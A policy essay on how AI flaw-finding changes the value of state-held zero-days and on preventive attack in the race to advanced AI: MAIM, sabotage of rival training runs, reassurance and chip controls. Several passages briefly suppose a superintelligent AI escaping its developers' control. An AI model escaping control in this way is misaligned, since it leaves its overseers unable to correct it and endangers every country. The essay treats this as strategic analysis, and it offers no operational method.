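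*Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) proposes the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models search heavily. The software's maker still doesn't know about the flaw, but exploit buyers have to assume that it will not last long, so they must decide earlier how much risk to take with it. Waiting is also riskier for the seller, because a rival customer may already own the same flaw or a model may find it before the sale.

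Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, set out earlier for Stuxnet, gives an idea of how much this would matter. Suppose that each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, that a gain next year is worth 0.9 times the same gain this year, and that using a flaw halves its chance of surviving until next year. The table shows what the flaw is worth to an owner who uses it only when the stakes reach a given level.

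| Lowest stakes at which the owner acts | P = 0.3 | P = 0.6 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.14 | 14.38 | 17.65 |
| 2 | **12.27** | 15.09 | 19.59 |
| 4 | 12.20 | 15.63 | 21.74 |
| 8 | 11.70 | **15.69** | 23.78 |
| 16 | 10.32 | 14.55 | **24.62** |
| 32 | 7.09 | 10.56 | 20.71 |

When persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the best threshold drops from 16 to 2 and the flaw loses half its value. An owner who used to act in one year out of three should now act in five years out of six, for as long as the flaw works.

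A persistence of 0.9 is close to the 0.87 that RAND's figures imply. At 0.3, a flaw would last about ten months on average. Nobody has shown that persistence has fallen that far. If the older risks stayed the same, defenders would have to find and fix about two thirds of an owner's secret flaws every year to lower persistence from 0.87 to 0.3. If they fixed a tenth each year, persistence would be 0.78 and the best threshold would be 8.

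The danger may also be temporary. The first thorough search of an old program will probably find the easy flaws, and those it misses may be safe from AI for a long time. If persistence is 0.3 for one year and then returns to 0.9, the owner should act at stakes of 4 or more. This threshold is higher than 2 because a flaw that survives the year will be valuable again, but it is still far below 16.

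### Reasons to keep waiting

AI may not find the flaws that governments hold. The evidence on this is indirect. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic's list had two findings marked as duplicates of known flaws in early September and more than 1,600 by November, over a fifth of the individually listed findings. So different searchers often find the same flaws. But many searchers probably use similar AI tools, and the flaws that skilled people found years ago could be of a different kind.

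The risk of losing an exploit also depends on the software it targets. D'Antoine expects AI companies to train their models on the most popular programs, so exploits for those would expire soonest. Joyce points out that Glasswing will not review most industrial controllers, city systems or old business software, and that some devices will never receive another update. A government holding an exploit for an obscure control system therefore has less reason to worry about Mythos. Stuxnet relied on both Windows zero-days and knowledge of Iran's centrifuge controls. Today, the zero-days would be much more likely to expire than that knowledge.

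A small chance of very high stakes can justify waiting even when a flaw is likely to expire. If the largest possible stakes in the table were 320 instead of 32, an owner with a persistence of only 0.3 should again wait for stakes of 16. A flaw that might decide a battle or prevent a rival from getting a nuclear weapon could be worth saving, even though it will probably be useless by the time the owner needs it. An owner who mainly steals business secrets has no comparable opportunity to wait for.

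Old flaws may also be easier to replace. The forum post notes that an intelligence agency that expects to have its own flaw-finding AI soon has less reason to value the flaws it already holds. The Cipher Brief likewise expects exploits made with AI to replace those that governments lose. Whether exploits can be replaced quickly was already a question in cyber strategy before Mythos. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines how AI might affect 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, including that cyber capabilities are transitory and that states can rapidly regenerate them. It concludes that the field is too varied to say in general whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

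Cheap replacement and fear of loss both lead owners to use their flaws more, but for opposite reasons. In the original model, losing a flaw costs its owner everything the flaw might have earned later. Suppose instead that the owner can always get an equally good one for 2 units before the next year begins. Losing the flaw then costs only 2, and the owner should act when

s ≥ w(P − S) × 2.

The right side is 0.81 when persistence is 0.9 and 0.27 when it is 0.3. Both are below the lowest possible stakes of 1, so the owner acts every year in either case, and a fall in persistence no longer changes the decision. The fall reduces the value of the owner's position by only about 6 per cent, from 95.1 to 89.7. Without replacements, the same fall halved the value.

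A government in this position would hack more often, but not because it feared losing an advantage if it waited. It would not expect to be weaker next year, so it would lack the motive for preventive war that Fearon and Powell describe.

Secret flaws may not stay easy to replace. Carlini and colleagues expect that software makers will eventually use AI to remove flaws before they release a program, which would leave fewer for attackers to find. An owner of secret flaws who foresees this has a reason to save any that AI seems unable to detect. A new exploit also does not by itself restore access that an attacker has lost.

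### Have governments used their flaws faster?

There seems to be no public record of a government using up its secret flaws because it expected AI to find them, although a limited search of public sources could easily miss one. The stockpile-burning hypothesis is therefore a prediction from theory. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. But attackers could be exploiting more flaws because AI helps them write exploits, or because there are more published flaws to choose from, and neither would mean that governments were using up their stockpiles.

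VulnCheck's count is weak evidence against a rush. By 9 November, VulnCheck had identified 442 published flaws that Anthropic had found, about 0.5 per cent of all flaws published in 2026. It knew of attackers exploiting only two of them, or 0.45 per cent. If governments had held many of the same flaws and hurried to use them before the patches came out, more of the 442 should have shown signs of attack. But a skilled attacker may leave no trace, and most of the flaws were in open-source programs that may not interest an intelligence agency. The low figure would also result if AI and governments had mostly found different flaws.

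Better evidence would be a government suddenly using expensive exploits against targets it would previously have left alone. Researchers would also need to rule out that the government was rushing to use one particular flaw before it was patched, as in the Exchange attacks of 2021. A well-informed agency could have started using its stock more freely in 2025, before anyone was looking for a rush, because AI had been getting better at finding flaws for months before April.

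Governments can also respond by reporting flaws instead of using them. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying and attacks. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the government must change how it retains flaws for offensive use because of the expected surge in discoveries. Moore and colleagues' model also supports reporting more flaws when others are likely to find them.

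### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This discovery could have been far more valuable to a spy agency than an ordinary software flaw. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

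An agency that could secretly read encrypted messages would face almost none of the tension in Axelrod and Iliev's model. Decrypting a recorded message leaves no sign on the sender's or the receiver's computer. Using the weakness would therefore hardly affect its chance of lasting another year, so *S* would nearly equal *P* and the threshold w(P − S)V would be close to zero. The agency should use it constantly, even for trivial gains, whether or not it expected the weakness to last. A weakness that let an attacker forge digital signatures, for example, would be harder to use quietly, because a victim might notice the forgery. The companies have not disclosed which kind they found.

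The two companies chose to give up at least part of the secret. They found weaknesses at about the same time, which suggests that other developers might not be far behind, although the statement does not establish that they found the same ones. Both companies also depend on the same cryptography as everyone else, so their decision resembles a government's choice to report a flaw. But the US government learned of the weaknesses first, so it may have a temporary advantage over other governments, depending on how much the companies told it.

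Even a vague announcement can help a rival by showing that there is something to find. AI agents turned one rough hint into an exploit, and Schneier quotes the programmer Simon Willison's comment that such speed appears incompatible with open-source embargoes. An announcement that names no algorithms gives rivals less help, but it also leaves most organisations unable to tell which of their systems are at risk.

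The remedy is to replace the cryptography, which takes much longer than installing a patch. The companies say that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Anyone else who knows of the weaknesses can now see that they will become less useful as the switch proceeds, and has a reason to collect as much as possible before it is complete. If the weaknesses affect encryption, the new standards will protect only messages sent after the switch, and an agency that has recorded earlier ones could still read them.

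## The race to advanced AI and the threat of preventive attack

A company that leads in finding software flaws can expect its rivals to catch up within months. Some writers think a lead in AI itself could last much longer, because the leader could use its AI to build better AI. They have in mind *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, and *superintelligence*, which would far surpass them. A government that expected a rival to build either one first might have little time left to stop it.

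### Why a lead might invite attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain how a small lead could grow. Suppose a company builds an AI that does first-rate AI research 100 times as fast as a person, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if they only sped up the field tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. The leader might then learn to locate every enemy submarine or shoot down every enemy missile, and so escape nuclear retaliation. It might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.

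This would be a severe commitment problem, because once the leading state had overwhelming power, nobody could hold it to a promise to leave its rivals alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses this problem to argue against an American race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about their own survival. If both assumptions are right, China has a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts both assumptions, but it is not evidence that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage.

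Either side could have a window of opportunity. The state that is behind can stop the leader only before the leader gains a decisive advantage. A leader that already has AGI would lose its monopoly once others built their own, so it might attack to prevent that.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded an AI data company. They think the fear of attack could keep the peace by deterring every state from seeking an AI monopoly. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that seeks dominance should expect its rivals to disable its project, and they could choose from several levels of force.

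| Step | What the attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and spy on their staff and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal a model, quietly spoil its training or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Delete code, or disable data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Physical strikes | Attack data centres or power plants with missiles or other weapons |
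| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, but they argue that the possibility of one is hard to remove because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

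In their view, MAIM already describes the situation between the superpowers, but it needs care to stay stable. They argue that each side should make clear in advance how it would respond to a dangerous project, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that a rival can tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. They also suggest an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

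MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less closely than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state that relies on MAIM threatens a preventive attack before its rival has finished building advanced AI. Debs and Monteiro's theory of nuclear programmes is therefore a closer guide, and it implies that the threat will work reliably only if rivals can see each other's projects.

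Opinions differ on how well the two countries can monitor each other's AI progress. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American progress closely, because American projects are probably not secure enough to keep it out. It also notes that influential people in China are more likely to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might know what American companies are doing without feeling threatened by it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, is more sceptical of MAIM as a whole, arguing that intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, that there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

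The saboteur's tools can also stop working. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single zero-day in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But such flaws may no longer stay secret for years, and companies can find and remove intruders. A state that waits until a rival is close to superintelligence may find it has lost its access, so it has some reason to act sooner. It also cannot prove that its threat is real by revealing its access, because the rival would then shut it out.

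### Nuclear weapons and the size of the shift

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about how dangerous the race is. One contributor is James Fearon, whose bargaining model underlies much of the theory of preventive war. He expects a much smaller shift in power than most writers on AI assume, at least between countries with nuclear weapons.

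Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, even for much richer enemies. AI could therefore bring its owner enormous economic growth without letting it conquer a nuclear-armed rival. For conquest to be possible, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

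A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden bombs at nearly the same time, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Suppose the enemy has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently. The chance of destroying them all is 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent for each weapon, it is 90 per cent, which leaves one chance in ten of losing a city. Two researchers who have studied the question made a similar point in a podcast interview with Rodriguez about a strike that was 95 per cent effective, which against these 100 weapons would leave about five.

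Fearon notes that the weaker side could also respond, for example with decoys, missiles that change course at random, submarines stationed in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, or bombs smuggled into the enemy's country in advance. He grants that such responses would be dangerous too, and that fear of a first strike could do harm in a severe crisis. But he sees no case for a panicked arms race or an attack on a rival's AI projects.

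The bargaining model supports Fearon's conclusion about deliberate nuclear war. In Powell's version, if war would destroy at least half of what is in dispute, a deal is possible however large the shift in power. A full nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy more than that. The threshold is higher in Fearon's own model. With the discount factor of 0.95 used before, a state with an even chance of winning now and none later would attack if war destroyed less than 90 per cent of the stakes. A nuclear war might well destroy more than that, but leaders who hoped to keep the fighting limited could expect to lose less.

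A greater weakness in Fearon's case is that governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for deterrence than what it can do. A government that wrongly thought its missiles were about to become useless would feel the same pressure as one that was right. Fearon's countermeasures also take time to build. The summary of Rodriguez's interview acknowledges that very fast progress could open a dangerous gap before the weaker side adapted.

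### Does faster progress make war more likely?

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the main danger is speed. In the same collection, he warns of a "preemptive war" in which a state attacks a rival because it thinks the rival's AI will soon neutralise its own nuclear weapons. By the usual definition, this would be a preventive war. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop the ideas, agreements and habits that made their rivalry safer, but Brundage thinks that AI could change the balance within weeks or months and that a government might feel it had to act on incomplete information.

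Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI may already have begun to speed up its own development, because AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. If progress doubles in speed and a rival stays six months behind, the gap in ability will be as large as a year's delay would have produced before. Military power would not necessarily grow as fast. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design has to pass through factories, budgets and thousands of decisions before an army can use it.

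Sarah Kreps reaches the opposite conclusion from Brundage about speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a quick race that both sides could observe would be safer than a long one that they could not. Her argument depends on rivals being able to follow each other's progress. She accepts that a state hoping for a temporary edge may prefer secrecy, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy. If they are right, faster progress could come with less openness, so governments would know less about their rivals' capabilities and have less time to assess them.

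Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, tried to judge the danger more systematically by building a framework of the variables that affect pressure for preventive war and applying it to three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and kept that conclusion in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to the newsletter Import AI, they think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring both explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that the first country to get it will stay ahead. These conditions resemble the ones Levy gives for preventive war in general, where the shift in power is large, fast and lasting.

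Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. This fits the bargaining model. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may expect to win easily, while a state that wants to stop it must act on a forecast and fight a stronger enemy. Still, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not attack to keep it.

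Rendall and colleagues see reasons both to doubt and to expect that states would fight over AI. Many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine nuclear powers going to war over activity that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take such a risk again if they saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. Policymakers' scepticism about superintelligence could therefore disappear when the danger was greatest.

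Rendall and colleagues criticise Fearon for discounting superintelligence because nobody can define it properly. They note that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. The criticism is fair, but Fearon's argument rests mainly on what a weaker nuclear power could do in response, and he says he has no considered view on AI that acts for itself. A country's submarines would not protect it from an AI that had escaped everyone's control. Fear of such an AI could lead a government to attack a rival's project even if it was sure that nuclear deterrence would survive.

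### When sabotage looks cheap

A government that would never start a nuclear war might still damage a rival's computers. It would gain from doing so if

qB > c + rL,

where *q* is the chance that sabotage works, *B* is the loss it would prevent, *c* is its direct cost, *r* is the added chance of a war and *L* is what the war would cost.

Suppose a state's loss would be 100 units if it lost the race, 1 if it carried out sabotage and 1,000 if it fought a war. The table gives the highest risk of war at which sabotage is still worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.95, delaying a permanent loss of 100 units by one year reduces its present value by only 5 units.

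| If sabotage succeeds | Chance of success | Highest acceptable risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stops for good | 50% | 4.9% |
| The rival stops for good | 10% | 0.9% |
| The rival loses a year | 50% | 0.15% |
| The rival loses a year | 10% | Sabotage never pays |

The dispute over MAIM is largely about whether sabotage works and whether it stays limited. How bad leaders think defeat would be also matters. If they thought losing the race would be as bad as the war, the first figure in the table would rise from about 5 per cent to about 50.

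The attacks on Iran suggest that sabotage or bombing is more likely to delay a rival than to stop it, since neither Stuxnet nor the bombing of 2025 seems to have held the nuclear programme back for long. An AI company whose training run failed would lose time and money, but it would keep its staff, chips and methods and could start again. A short delay is worth little to a saboteur unless they are close enough behind to overtake in that time.

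Covert sabotage probably has the best chance of staying limited. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may blame a failure on bad luck. But they also want it to be common knowledge that each side is ready to sabotage the other. A company that expects sabotage will look harder for it and may suspect it when a run fails for ordinary reasons. Missile strikes would leave no doubt about who was responsible. Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States and Israel bombed it, but both leading AI powers have them.

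Mueller, writing in the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, sorts the ways of preventing such attacks into defence, threats and reassurance. Defence is less effective than usual against attacks that carry little risk for the attacker, because a government may try one even if it will probably fail. Threats of punishment are hard to carry out when the victim cannot prove who attacked. Mueller adds that China may not want to stop American AI at all. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use, in which case sabotage would damage what it hoped to steal.

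Game theorists at RAND have modelled the choice between holding back and attacking. An earlier RAND study treated it as a decision about whether to speed up, in which each country weighs the benefits of being first against the risks of AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) modelled a series of games between the United States and China. Mutual sabotage was the dominant outcome, and it got worse when Root added decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike. Shared risks left more room for cooperation.

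An example with invented numbers shows how shared risks can do this. The table lists what one state gains from each combination of choices, and the same payoffs apply to its rival with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 1 |
| State sabotages | 4 | 2 |

Each state does better to sabotage whatever its rival does, so both sabotage and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Now suppose that any sabotage makes both sides hurry and neglect safety, which lowers each side's payoff by 2. If the rival holds back, sabotage now brings only 2, so a state does better to hold back as well and get 3. If the rival sabotages, holding back brings –1 and sabotage brings 0. Each state should now hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

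Katzke and Futerman call this second situation a trust dilemma, and think it describes the race to superintelligence better than the first. If they are right, evidence of a rival's intentions matters a great deal, because neither side gains by cheating on a partner it trusts. But neither Root's models nor this example can show how governments weigh the shared risk. An official who thinks the danger of losing control is small is still in the situation the first table describes.

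### Making restraint believable

The leading state could try to solve the commitment problem by persuading its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. The paper calls the danger "trampling", meaning the use of overwhelming AI to threaten another country's survival.

Spending money to show good intentions would not work, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack. Suppose both would gain 10 units by avoiding it, and the aggressive state would gain another 50 by attacking its rival later. The aggressive state would then pay any amount that the peaceful one would. A better signal is a penalty that applies only if a state breaks its word. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it attacked. With the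 numbers above, the deposit would have to be worth more than 50 units, and losing even a very large sum might not matter to a state that dominated the world.

Patell and Guest also consider building AI that cannot help with trampling or refuses to. Rivals would then have to verify how each known system behaves and that no secret one exists. The systems could not be allowed to help design a successor without the same limits, and even ordinary research might produce something an army could use. Developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably. Intentions also change, and a new president, or the same one with much more power, may not feel bound by an old promise.

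Patell and Guest doubt that these measures could fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would soon have decisive AI and would want to use it. Real governments are less certain, so they are easier to reassure. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if it is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against China. Multiplied together, these give a 10 per cent risk that the United States would use such an advantage against China. If Chinese leaders would attack at a risk of 8 per cent, the United States would only need to lower the last figure from 40 per cent to below 32. The reassurance also needs to last only until China catches up or finds another source of security.

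A second approach does not depend on trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They want to avoid disaster whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it. This resembles the American response to the Soviet bomb, when rearmament made waiting less frightening.

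Rideout and MAIM have conflicting aims. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable, and warn that even rumours of fortified data centres could alarm a rival, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want sabotage to do less damage. Resilience is probably the safer goal for a country that is behind, because it reduces what the country stands to lose. It is less clearly safer for the leader, since a rival may see stronger protection as preparation for a bid to dominate.

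The leader could also limit its own growth, as Chadefaux's theory suggests. Some writers have proposed international limits on superintelligence, or a worldwide pause in developing the most advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary pause would fail, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause and each side would suspect the other of continuing development in secret. Brundage is more hopeful about checking compliance, since the most capable systems need large numbers of chips that inspectors could track. But Rendall and colleagues expect better methods to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, so tracking chips might eventually stop working.

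The navies that accepted limits in 1922 could check compliance by counting ships. Inspectors could count chips too, but Brundage notes that it is hard to verify how they are used, and a limit that owners could secretly evade would not reassure anyone. If only the United States slowed down, China would have less to fear, but Americans would have more reason to worry about being overtaken.

### Chips and oil

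American controls on the sale of AI chips to China resemble the American oil embargo against Japan in 1941. In both cases, the United States and its partners controlled something that a rival needed and could not quickly replace. Japan could hope to seize oil in the Dutch East Indies. China claims Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a war over the island more likely.

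The two cases differ greatly, however. Japan burned its oil, and without more, its navy would have stopped operating within about two years. Chips keep working after a country can no longer buy them, and China's ships and aircraft don't depend on the newest chips. The cutoff is also incomplete. Rendall and colleagues cite repeated decisions to loosen the controls, including one that allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

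Capturing Taiwan would also do less to secure China's chip supply than Japan expected capturing oilfields to do for its oil supply. Advanced chips also depend on companies in the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, as Brundage's account of the supply chain shows. China could not count on keeping the factories running without them, but it could deprive American companies of most of their new chips by blockading or invading the island. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead, a war over Taiwan might look like a way to delay it. Such a war would be extremely destructive, and there is no evidence that they are planning one for this reason.

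The closest parallel with 1941 may be in how export controls affect a rival's view of the future. Japan's leaders thought giving in would only bring larger demands from a stronger United States. Chip controls could likewise persuade China that the United States means to keep it permanently behind. By slowing China's progress, the controls also widen the shift in power that might give it a reason to attack.

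Selling more chips could ease that fear, and Brundage suggests making sales conditional on safety standards that inspectors can check. Chips last for years, so a large sale would be a more lasting concession than the oil deliveries Japan wanted in 1941. But Brundage also proposes remote switches that could turn the chips off if the buyer broke the rules. The switches would make selling safer for the United States, but they would also give China less reason to rely on the chips.
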